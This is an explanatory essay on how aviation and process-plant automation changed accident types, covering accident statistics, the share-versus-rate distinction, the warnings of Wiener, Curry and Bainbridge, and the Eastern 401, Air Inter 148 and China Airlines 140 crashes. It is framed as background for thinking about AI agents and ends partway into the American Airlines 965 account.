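# How accidents changed as aviation and industrial automation grew more capable, and what this suggests about AI agents

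## Accident rates, accident types and what was automated

Automation means giving a machine control work that people used to do, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, keeping a chemical reactor at its temperature or stopping a train at a red signal. Since the mid-twentieth century, airlines, process plants (refineries, chemical works, power stations) and railways have automated much of this work, and flying has become much safer over the same period.

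Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the longest public count of airliner accidents, covers 2,219 accidents to large jets in about 998 million departures since 1959. From 2006–2015 to 2016–2025, the accident rate fell by 35%, the rate of accidents in which the airline lost the aircraft by 58%, and the fatal accident rate by 60%. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller-driven airliners. It reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of just over a third in the rate.

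A falling accident total can hide changes in the types of accident, so we also need to ask which types disappeared as machines took over the work, which remained, and which could not have happened without the automation. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. Their users, like airline pilots, increasingly supervise work they once did by hand. How far the comparison holds is a separate question, best considered after the accident record.

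### What counts as an accident

Boeing counts an event as an accident if the aircraft is substantially damaged, or someone dies or is seriously hurt, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left. It excludes sabotage, hijacking and military action. The definition includes less serious events than the word "accident" suggests. Ten of the 36 jet accidents that Boeing lists for 2025 were tail strikes, in which the rear of the fuselage touches the runway, and none injured anyone.

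A *fatal accident* is one in which someone, on board or not, dies of an injury within 30 days. In October 2025, a Boeing 747 freighter veered off the runway at Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle. All four people on board survived, but the accident counts as fatal because two people outside the aircraft died.

A *hull loss* is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* points out that aircraft lose value as they age, so damage that an airline would once have repaired can later make the same aircraft a hull loss. One of Boeing's six hull losses for 2025 was a 46-year-old 727 freighter that landed in Colombia after part of its landing gear failed. Nobody was hurt, and Boeing classes the damage as substantial, a grade below "destroyed". Because hull losses depend partly on an aircraft's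 value, IATA stopped publishing hull-loss rates in its report on 2025.

An *accident rate* is the number of accidents per unit of exposure. The unit is usually a million flights because, according to Boeing, accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with hours flown, aircraft in service or passenger miles. Landing takes up about 1% of a 90-minute flight but accounted for 35% of fatal accidents in 2016–2025, whereas cruise takes up 57% of the time and accounted for 10%. This suggests that risk depends more on the number of landings than on the time spent in cruise.

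Accident rates also correct for growth in the number of flights. Boeing's count of accidents fell by only about 20% between the last two decades, but departures rose by 22%. The rate therefore fell by about 34% (0.80 / 1.22 = 0.66), which matches Boeing's figure of 35% after allowing for rounding.

Organizations differ in what they include in their accident counts, and their results for 2025 differ enough to look like figures for different years. The third count below comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport.

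| Source | What it covers | Accidents in 2025 | Fatal accidents in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Commercial jets above 27,216 kg | 36 | 3 |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | 51 | 8 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes above 5,700 kg | 85 | 4 |

ICAO counted 85 accidents and IATA 51, probably in large part because ICAO includes serious injuries in undamaged aircraft and IATA does not. ICAO still has fewer fatal accidents, probably because it counts only scheduled flights. A trend therefore has to be measured within one source. Even then, counts from different years may not be fully comparable. IATA notes that its damage threshold of one million dollars has not been adjusted since 2005, so inflation has brought milder events into the count, and the true improvement is somewhat larger than the published one.

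The first row omits the largest disaster of 2025, the June crash of Air India Flight 171, which killed 241 people on board. Boeing and Airbus both leave out accidents whose cause investigators have not yet determined. Boeing counts 1,115 deaths on board for 2016–2025, and adding Flight 171 would raise that by more than a fifth. Such cases can enter the record years later. An EgyptAir crash from 2016 appears in the 2026 edition because the international group that classifies accidents recently moved it from "unknown" to "fire".

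Fatal accidents are so few that a single year's figures are a poor guide to the trend, which is why Airbus uses ten-year moving averages. ICAO reports that fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people, some of them on the ground.

### How an accident gets its type

The standard list of accident types is CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017). CAST is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a body of government officials and industry leaders. Two of its categories matter more than the rest for the history of automation:

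- *Controlled flight into terrain*: a flyable aircraft hits ground, water or an obstacle with no loss of control. Typically the crew does not know how close the ground is.
- *Loss of control in flight*: the aircraft leaves its intended path and the crew does not recover it. Stalls belong here. In a stall the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

An accident can have several categories. If an engine fails and the crew then loses control, coders record both, because both matter for preventing future accidents. But if a chart counted every category, its bars would add up to more than the number of accidents and wouldn't show each category's share of accidents. CAST therefore separately assigns each fatal accident one principal category. Boeing uses these in its charts, so each of the 31 fatal accidents it charts for 2016–2025 appears once. CAST uses the same charts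 to see where risk has shifted and whether a safety measure has worked.

Sorting accidents into categories loses detail, and the boundaries between categories require judgement. Under the CAST/ICAO rules, a loss of control that results directly from a component failure is classified only as a component failure. If the failure was less severe and the loss of control merely followed it, both categories apply.

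A bigger difficulty for studying automation is that the categories mostly describe what happened to the aircraft. Component failures have a category, but there is none for crews that misunderstand working automation, although the entry for navigation errors does mention "improper programming of aircraft navigation systems". If a crew misunderstands what the autopilot is doing and the aircraft flies into a hill, the accident is recorded as controlled flight into terrain. Boeing's list for 2025 includes a United Airlines 787 that "experienced altitude excursions after autopilot disconnection", with one serious injury. A reader cannot tell from that line whether the autopilot failed, the crew switched it off or something else disturbed it. Only an investigation report can settle such questions, so the statistics have to be read alongside individual cases.

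### Why a share can rise while the danger does not

An *accident share* is the fraction of all accidents, or of all deaths, that one type of accident accounts for. Most careless claims about automation and accidents mistake a share for a rate.

Suppose accidents of type A happen 2.0 times per million flights and accidents of type B 0.2 times. B's share is 0.2 divided by 2.2, or 9%. Engineers then find a remedy that cuts A's rate to 0.2, so B's share rises to 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 50%.

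| | Rate of A | Rate of B | All accidents | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 9% |
| After the remedy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| After the remedy, if B also halves | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33% |

In the second row, B grows from a small share of accidents to half of them, though a passenger is exactly as likely to be in a B accident as before. In the third row, B is half as frequent as before, but its share has still more than tripled.

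FlightGlobal (2008) reported that loss of control was overtaking controlled flight into terrain as the leading cause of death in jet accidents. Loss-of-control accidents had risen only slightly, from four in all of 2007 to five so far in 2008. The larger change was the decline in terrain collisions since airlines fitted equipment that warns crews of rising ground. By 2008, only 5% of the world's commercial jets lacked it.

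According to Airbus' figures, the fatal accident rate fell over the last 20 years by 94% for controlled flight into terrain and by 72% for loss of control. These rates are now 6% and 28% of what they were, so the ratio of fatal loss-of-control accidents to fatal terrain collisions rose nearly fivefold. Someone looking only at each type's share of fatal accidents could wrongly conclude that pilots lose control more often than they used to.

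Looking only at the total accident rate can also mislead. Suppose the remedy for A creates a new type of accident, C, which happens 0.1 times per million flights. The total still falls from 2.2 to 0.5, which hides the deaths that the remedy now causes. To show that automation created a type of accident, one needs either a rate for that type that rises from near zero or individual accidents that could not have happened as they did without the automation. Each type's share of accidents is still useful for deciding where to direct safety work next.

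### Three kinds of automation, and four generations of jet

"Automation" covers machines that do quite different jobs, and they leave different work to the people around them.

The simplest automated job is holding a value steady. A basic autopilot repeatedly measures the aircraft's heading or altitude, compares it with the value the pilot has set, and moves the controls to reduce the difference. A process control loop in a chemical plant works the same way, opening or closing a valve to keep the level in a tank near the desired value. The pilot or plant operator still chooses the value and has to notice if the system stops holding it.

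A *flight management system* is a computer that stores a route and steers the aircraft along it by changing the values the autopilot holds. The pilot's work shifts from steering to entering and checking the route. The pilot's mistakes also change, because a wrong entry may have no visible effect until the aircraft reaches that part of the route.

Other automation limits what the operator can do. *Envelope protection* is flight-control software that stops pilot commands from taking the aircraft beyond set limits of angle, speed or load. It depends on *fly-by-wire*, in which the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. On railways, *automatic train protection* brakes a train that passes a stop signal or exceeds a permitted speed. Industrial plants have shutdown systems that cut the feed or close valves when pressure or temperature crosses a limit,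 whatever the operator is doing. A pilot can normally override an autopilot, but these systems override the operator. This helps when the operator makes a mistake, but it is dangerous when the sensors give false readings.

These three kinds arrived in that order on airliners, but not everywhere. Railways had mechanical devices that stopped a train at a red signal long before they had computers.

Airbus sorts jets into four generations that follow the sequence fairly closely.

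| Generation | From | What was new | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, early jets | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autoflight | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 |
| 2, integrated autoflight | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | Boeing 727, early 737s and 747s, DC-9, A300 |
| 3, computerised cockpits | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warnings | Boeing 757 and 767, later 737s, A310, MD-80 |
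| 4, fly-by-wire | 1988 | Envelope protection | A320, A330, A350, Boeing 777 and 787, Embraer E-Jets |

The date is when a generation began, not when a particular aircraft was built, so a new Boeing 737 MAX is still generation 3. Generation 4 aircraft flew 59% of all jet flights in 2025.

Later generations of aircraft have lower accident rates, but the grouping doesn't by itself show why, because each generation introduced several changes at once. The third brought navigation computers and better displays, but also terrain warnings, which sound an alarm and leave the pilot to pull up. Airbus has a stake in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025, though it credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. The timing also calls for caution, because Boeing places "dramatic improvements" in the fatal accident rate in the first decade of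 the jet age, when no airliner had a computerised cockpit and the autopilot did little more than hold what the pilot had set.

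## Early autopilot accidents and the warnings of 1980 and 1983

Controlled flight into terrain was a serious danger in the first jet decades. Wiener and Curry (1980) report in *Flight-Deck Automation* that such accidents fell dramatically, in the United States and worldwide, after Congress mandated a terrain alarm, the ground proximity warning system, in 1974. They give no counts by accident type. They attribute more than half of all aircraft accidents to "human error", but warn that the term can cover controllers, mechanics and dispatchers as well as pilots.

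Early autopilots did not protect against hitting the ground, and they could create another danger if they stopped holding altitude and nobody noticed. Wiener and Curry cite a Pan American Boeing 707 that was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot quietly disengaged. The aircraft was in a steep downward spiral before the crew acted, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines crew had much less room to recover because they were flying at only 2,000 feet.

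### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 left New York for Miami on the evening of 29 December 1972 with 163 passengers and 13 crew. The aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011, had been in service for four months and had a new type of autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had the cockpit voice recording and a data recorder that logged 62 measurements, so its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

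As the crew prepared to land, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked did not come on. The captain cycled the landing gear, but the light stayed off. At 23:34, on a moonless night, the crew broke off the approach and climbed to 2,000 feet. Controllers later turned them west, over the Everglades.

At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens assembly and jammed it while trying to put it back. At 23:37:08 the captain sent the second officer down to a bay under the cockpit, where an optical sight showed whether the nose gear had locked.

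At about this point the aircraft dipped and lost 100 feet. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed against the control column as he turned to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilots the crew had selected, was enough to release the altitude hold. The autopilot stayed on, in a mode called *control wheel steering*, which keeps the nose at the angle the pilot last set. A light push on the controls changes that angle.

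In steady level flight, a pilot may see no difference between the two modes. But when engine power falls, an autopilot holding altitude raises the nose to stay level, while one holding the nose angle lets the aircraft sink. When the mode changed, a small light on the panel went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' displays, but there was no disconnection warning.

Thirty seconds later, after a controller requested a new heading, one of the pilots corrected the lost 100 feet, but nobody restored the altitude hold. Over the next few minutes one or both pilots reduced engine power, perhaps by knocking the throttles while reaching for the light or on purpose because the airspeed was a little high. The aircraft began to descend.

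The captain and first officer spent more than two minutes discussing how the lens might have been installed incorrectly. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude, and no one on the recording mentioned it. An amber light should also have flashed, but Eastern's version of the equipment suppressed it at low altitude. The second officer came back up and said it was pitch dark below and he could see nothing. A company maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit went down to help him.

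A controller in Miami then saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display. At 23:41:40 he asked, "how are things comin' along out there?", without mentioning the altitude. His display sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps, and the crew answered at once that they would like to turn back, so he did not think there was an emergency. At 23:42:05, during the turn, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the marsh seven seconds later. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died. The only failure investigators found in the aircraft was two burned-out bulbs.

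The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to watch their instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. The instruments were working and would have shown the descent. The board also criticized how the crew, the airline and the industry used the autopilot. The captain had not made sure that one pilot was watching the flight. Eastern required pilots to use the autopilot's more automated modes, so they had little practice with control wheel steering. Other Eastern pilots also did not know how light a push would change the aircraft's attitude. Pilots relied on the autopilot more than the people who designed and certified it had expected, and the board saw this reliance growing as the equipment became more reliable.

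In the accident statistics, Flight 401 is a case of controlled flight into terrain, a label that leaves out the release of the altitude hold. The crew were relying on that function, and their inattention would have done no harm if a small push had not turned it off. But the autopilot had also made it seem safe for everyone to look away. The first officer could hardly have spent four minutes on a light fitting if he had been flying by hand.

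### The errors Wiener and Curry expected

By 1980, microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of what pilots still did by hand. Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Curry, of NASA, asked whether every function that could be automated should be. They suspected that cockpit automation might already have passed the point where adding more made flying safer. They had no accident rates to support this, only cases chosen as illustrations, which can show that a kind of error happens but not how often.

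The clearest case is the crash of a Swift Aire Lines Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, after takeoff from Los Angeles in March 1979. It carried a device that senses a loss of engine power and automatically turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind (feathers them), so that a dead engine causes less drag. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush after a failure. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the propeller of the right engine, which was healthy. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

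Crews had accidents both when they obeyed alarms and when they did not. At Denver in 1976, a false stall warning went off as a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off at around 150 knots. The crew abandoned the takeoff, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they had a split second to decide and could not safely assume this one was false. At Rochester, New York, in 1978, an Allegheny Airlines captain continued an approach through three ground proximity warnings, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the end.

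Crews made other errors when setting up the equipment. One crew entered their starting latitude as north instead of south. Neither they nor the navigation computer detected the mistake until after takeoff, and they had to fly back because they could not reset the system in the air.

Wiener and Curry also expected pilots to lose manual skill, but in 1980 they knew of no accident in which this had been cited as a factor. Their evidence came from training staff, who had noticed the loss in copilots moving from highly automated wide-body jets to older types. One training manager had doubled the en-route training time for these copilots. Many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot on their own initiative to stay in practice.

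Their most useful distinction is between automating control and automating monitoring. An autopilot flies the plane while the pilot monitors it, whereas a ground proximity warning system monitors the pilot's flying. An airline can have a lot of one and little of the other. Automating both relieves fatigue but risks boredom, complacency and a loss of competence. Automated monitoring had also grown with little planning, usually by adding an alarm after each serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions, and the 747 had 455.

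Wiener and Curry thought it plausible, though they had no data, that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Operators of equipment that often fails expect trouble and become good at handling it, while operators of equipment that almost never fails seldom have to handle any. Moderately reliable equipment works well enough that people trust it, but still fails often enough to catch them unprepared.

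They thought it unrealistic to call for a halt to automation, and instead drew up 15 guidelines, which Wiener later reprinted in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993). Operators should be able to see easily what a system is doing and check what someone has entered into it. Training should cover what correct operation looks like, so that people can recognise when something is abnormal. An alarm that can go off for several reasons should show which one applies. If automation leaves people with too little to do, designers should give them real duties connected with the main task, since invented work would only distract them. Several of these guidelines would have helped in the cases above, but a crew with a quick way to test a stall warning would still have had no time to use it at 150 knots.

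### Why a human backup may not work

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led managers, designers and regulators to call for operators to be removed from such systems. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the people who remain. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

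She argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable will try to remove them, but designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. The designer also can't remove the operator completely, because a person still has to do whatever the designer can't work out how to automate. People are given these *residual tasks* whether or not they are good at them, and perhaps without much thought about how to support them. The tasks are mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

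Operators need manual skill to take over from an automatic system. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible and the process settled smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced again. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting an unexpected swing, because it could come from a fault in the process or from the operator's own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, and the job then requires more skill than usual.

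It also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is an understanding of how the plant behaves, which people build by controlling it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once operated them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

The second kind is a picture of what the plant is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time, and must act on very little information.

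Drawing on vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can watch a source of information effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm must therefore detect rare faults, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

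The half-hour figure may not apply to monitoring a complex system. Wiener and Curry had pointed out that vigilance research mostly tested simple perception, such as noticing a light, whereas watching a complex system involves reasoning. They treated it as an open question whether that kind of monitoring also gets worse with time. Flight 401 doesn't settle the question, because its autopilot had been on for only about six minutes after the missed approach, and the crew were busy with something else, not tired from watching the instruments.

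Bainbridge thought a more serious difficulty was that a person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, because it decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors by more exact criteria. Those are also the reasons a company installs it. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement would be good enough to approve decisions it was not good enough to make. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". This applies most strongly to computers that make complex decisions, and less to simple functions such as altitude hold, which a pilot can check by looking at an altimeter.

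She also thought the job was a bad one because it was boring, carried a lot of responsibility, and gave people no chance to gain or keep the abilities it required. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Her remedies and their limits

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown after a failure where stopping the process is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot simply be shut down, because someone or something has to keep it under control. If a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, people cannot respond in time and the automatic response has to be reliable. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have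 practised until they no longer need to think about them, but only if someone has foreseen the type of failure.

She thinks alarms are necessary, perhaps even alarms on the alarms, but that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Operators who have come to depend on computer displays are also in trouble if those displays fail in an emergency.

Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" therefore recommended that automatic systems watch for unusual changes in the variables they control, and that they fail obviously. It also argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. The company then loses part of the advantage it bought the computer for.

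Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She knew that some managers would find this laughable, and said they must then provide simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. She saw a contradiction in training operators to follow written procedures and then relying on their intelligence in situations the procedures don't cover.

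Bainbridge concluded with what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Few managers will find it easy to spend the most on training for rare events. Her point differs from Wiener and Curry's guess about moderately reliable equipment. They were asking which equipment is most likely to catch people unprepared, while she was asking how hard it is to stay ready for a failure, however rare.

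She thought automation was useful in some situations. In one experiment she cites, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot gave better results in a cockpit simulator, where there were many things to attend to. She took this to mean that computer help is best used when people are busy.

### Five claims that accidents can test

By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited Bainbridge's paper and 564 that cited Wiener and Curry's. These counts measure only influence. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), credits Bainbridge with predicting concerns that later showed up in accidents. Strauch had worked at the NTSB, which gives the judgement some weight. Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies, and each step could be wrong. It reports no experiment of her own and no accident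 data.

She did not claim that automation makes accidents more frequent overall, so a falling accident rate does not refute her. Nor can Flight 401 confirm a prediction published 11 years after it. Her argument can, however, be restated as five claims that later accidents could support or count against:

1. Accidents in automated systems concentrate in the work left to people, mainly monitoring, diagnosis and takeover. The claim fails if most of these accidents come from machine faults that no operator was expected to catch or manage.
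2. People who mainly monitor lose the skills they need to take over. If so, operators with little recent practice should handle takeovers worse than those with more. If practice makes no difference, the claim is wrong.
3. People do not reliably notice when automation that normally works well has stopped doing its job. Accident reports can support this by showing long delays while working instruments displayed the problem. They cannot refute it alone, because crews who notice in time do not have accidents, so incident records and experiments matter too.
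4. People cannot check in real time the decisions of a computer chosen because it decides better than they do. They will therefore accept some wrong decisions and overrule some right ones. It would count against this if operators regularly caught the computer's errors using only what they knew at the time.
5. The more reliable the automation, the more training people need for its rare failures, especially once those with manual experience have retired. The claim fails if operators who never did the work by hand cope with such failures as well as their predecessors did, without extra training.

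## Computerised cockpits and mode confusion, 1988 to 1996

The crew of Eastern Flight 401 lost their altitude hold because a light push on the controls put the autopilot into another mode. The computerised airliners of the 1980s, including the fly-by-wire Airbus A320 that entered service in 1988, gave crews more modes to keep track of. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. An *automation surprise* is anything the automation does that the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. It can happen even when the operator knows which mode the automation is in.

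Three accidents between 1992 and 1995, which killed 510 people, show different ways in which computers came to do something other than what the crew intended.

### How an autoflight system changes mode

An autoflight system combines an autopilot with an automatic throttle, which sets engine power. A mode is the rule the system is following at a given moment. One mode holds an altitude, another descends at a chosen rate, and another follows a radio beam down to the runway. Separate modes govern direction, climb or descent, and engine power, so pilots have to keep track of several modes at once. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an entry in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) library of accident histories, lists eleven autopilot modes on the Airbus A300-600.

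Pilots choose modes with buttons and set target values with knobs on a panel below the windscreen. The system also changes modes by itself. If a pilot sets 4,000 feet and starts a descent, the system leaves the descent mode near 4,000 feet, levels the aircraft and holds that altitude. The pilot nearly always wants this, but may have set the altitude some time ago and since decided to go lower.

Something like this happened to an A300 crew in March 1985. According to the FAA, the plane reached the selected altitude and the autopilot switched to holding it while the crew still wanted to descend. They pushed the nose down by hand, and the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring it back up. The nose rose to 24 degrees before the crew recovered.

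Because the system can change modes on its own, pilots cannot tell which mode is active from the last button they pressed. The European authorities that certified the A320 therefore required a separate display of the active mode and of any *armed* modes, which take over when some condition is met. The A320 shows these as abbreviations on each pilot's main flight display.

A mode error can then arise without any equipment failing. The pilot, unaware that the mode has changed, makes an input that would have been right for the earlier mode, and the system applies it under a different rule. No fault alarm sounds, so the crew have to notice the mode abbreviation or see that the aircraft is behaving oddly.

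### Air Inter Flight 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 with 96 people on board was approaching Strasbourg from Lyon. The crew had planned to approach one end of the runway and then circle to land from the other. The controller warned that this would mean a delay, so they accepted a direct approach, which used a radio beacon that gave direction and distance but no guidance on descent. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the controller then gave them headings to fly back towards the start of the approach.

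The last turn did not put the aircraft in line with the runway. Within a short time, the crew had to correct their direction, extend the flaps, lower the landing gear and begin the descent. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

The A320's panel had one knob and one small window for two ways of descending. The pilot set a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode, or an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode. A single button switched both the descent mode and the steering reference, pairing vertical speed with heading and flight path angle with ground track. The captain was flying headings given by the controller, so he had to press the button before he could set an angle. If he did not, turning the knob to 33 would have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* explains that the window would then have shown "-33" where the captain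 expected "-3.3", with the mode's abbreviation nearby.

The aircraft left level flight at 5,000 feet and descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended 800. About 45 seconds later it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, killing 87 of the people on board. At the intended rate, losing that much height would have taken about three minutes.

The flight recorders did not store which pair of modes was in use, so the investigators had to infer it by simulation. As the A320's autopilot nears its target rate, it eases off the controls with a small jolt. The simulation predicted this jolt at a descent rate of 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and about 1,965 in flight path angle mode. The recording showed it at about 2,250, matching vertical speed mode. Even the steepest angle the panel could accept, 9.9 degrees, would have produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute.

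This is good evidence about the mode, but it can't show what the captain believed. He may have forgotten to change modes, or known the mode and dialled the number from his briefing out of habit. The commission's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls these explanations "quite probable" and a fault in the panel "very improbable", but doesn't present either judgement as proven. Retellings that treat the mode error as established claim more than the investigators did.

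The crew's instruments showed the high descent rate, whatever its cause. The nose was unusually low and the speed was rising. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it, but neither pilot corrected the descent rate. The commission found that both were concentrating on lining up with the runway and had left the descent entirely to the autopilot. They had also omitted many of the required callouts and the checks of height against distance. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 on the A320.

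Less than seven weeks earlier, he had overridden the autopilot on another A320 when its descent rate unexpectedly rose to 5,000 feet per minute as it was about to level off. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer could explain that event. His response suggests that he could recognise an excessive descent rate when he was paying attention to it.

Airbus changed the window to show the full figure, "-3300", so that a descent rate no longer looked like an angle. Before the final report, French authorities acted to warn operators about confusing the two modes. *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) records that they had done so by 20 February 1992, a month after the crash. Air Inter had not fitted terrain warning equipment to its A320s, so the crew had no alarm to warn them that they were too close to the ground.

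### China Airlines Flight 140

On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer of an A300-600 with 271 people on board was flying by hand towards the runway at Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered a lever just below the throttle knobs that starts a *go-around*, in which the crew abandon the landing, add power and climb. The lever moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when they grip the throttles. The captain knew that go-around mode was active and said so more than once.

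The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) reconstructs the 100 seconds that followed.

| Seconds after the lever moved | Crew | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Captain points out that the first officer triggered the lever | Power has risen and the aircraft levels off above its approach path |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | Autopilots start in go-around mode |
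| 15–32 | First officer keeps pushing the nose down | Autopilots move the stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit |
| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | Stabiliser stays where it is |
| 52 | First officer has just said he still cannot push the nose down | Anti-stall function increases engine power |
| 58 | Captain takes over and pushes fully forward | Aircraft starts to climb |
| 66 | Captain gives up the landing and adds power | Climb becomes steep |
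| 81 | Crew try to lower the nose | Nose reaches 53 degrees and the aircraft stalls |
| 100 | | Aircraft hits the ground |

Two surfaces at the tail control the angle of the nose. The pilot's control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the horizontal stabiliser. The autopilot can also tilt the stabiliser itself, which has about three times the area of the elevators. Normally the two surfaces stay closely aligned. In go-around mode the autopilot was set to climb, so as the first officer used the elevators to push the nose down, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to raise it. For a while the two effects nearly cancelled out, which hid the growing mismatch.

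In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot, but in the landing and go-around modes no amount of force would. The reason given in the operating manual, which the FAA quotes, was that pilots should be able to override an autopilot that was behaving abnormally. The manual also warned that the autopilot would keep adjusting the stabiliser against the pilot, which could be hazardous. At Nagoya the first officer pushed for about half a minute and the autopilot stayed on. The design was the opposite of Flight 401's, but in both accidents the pilots did not understand how pushing on the column affected their autopilot.

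The captain told the first officer at 25 seconds, and again at 40, that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Pressing the landing mode button could not cancel this mode. The crew first had to select other modes for both direction and climb or descent. The captain had read the mode display correctly, so a clearer one would not have been enough. The crew did not know how to leave the mode or what the autopilot was doing to the stabiliser while they stayed in it.

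They also had little chance of noticing the stabiliser move. Its indicators were on the centre console, outside a pilot's forward view and hard to read in a dark cockpit. The sound that normally accompanied stabiliser movement was switched off while the autopilot was engaged. The anti-stall function then made recovery harder. It added power, and because the engines hung below the wings, the extra power forced the nose up. The function was designed for an aircraft with a normally set stabiliser.

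Airbus already knew of the hazard. Besides the 1985 incident, a captain approaching Helsinki in 1989 had triggered the same lever and pushed against the autopilot. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed the control column with 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as recommended, and China Airlines postponed it until the aircraft was due for other maintenance. The aircraft was above 400 feet the whole time the first officer was pushing against the autopilots, so the modification would probably have disconnected them.

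The crash killed 264 people. Seven of the twelve factors that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists concern the aircraft's design, its manual or the missing modification. The others include poor coordination between the pilots and the captain's delay in taking over. The FAA's account says the investigation focused primarily on flight crew error, which understates what the commission found.

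In recommendations to the FAA four months after the crash, the NTSB (1994) asked for training on the danger of pushing against the autopilot, a better alert when the stabiliser moves, and a review of the autopilot's logic so that a sufficient push would disconnect it in any mode and at any altitude. The FAA gave American operators 60 days to install Airbus's modification, while French regulators allowed 24 months.

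### American Airlines Flight 965

A crew can also give the computer a wrong destination. On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley between mountains. The crew had planned to land from one end of the runway, but the controller offered them a straight-in approach to the other. They accepted, which left them high and short of time.

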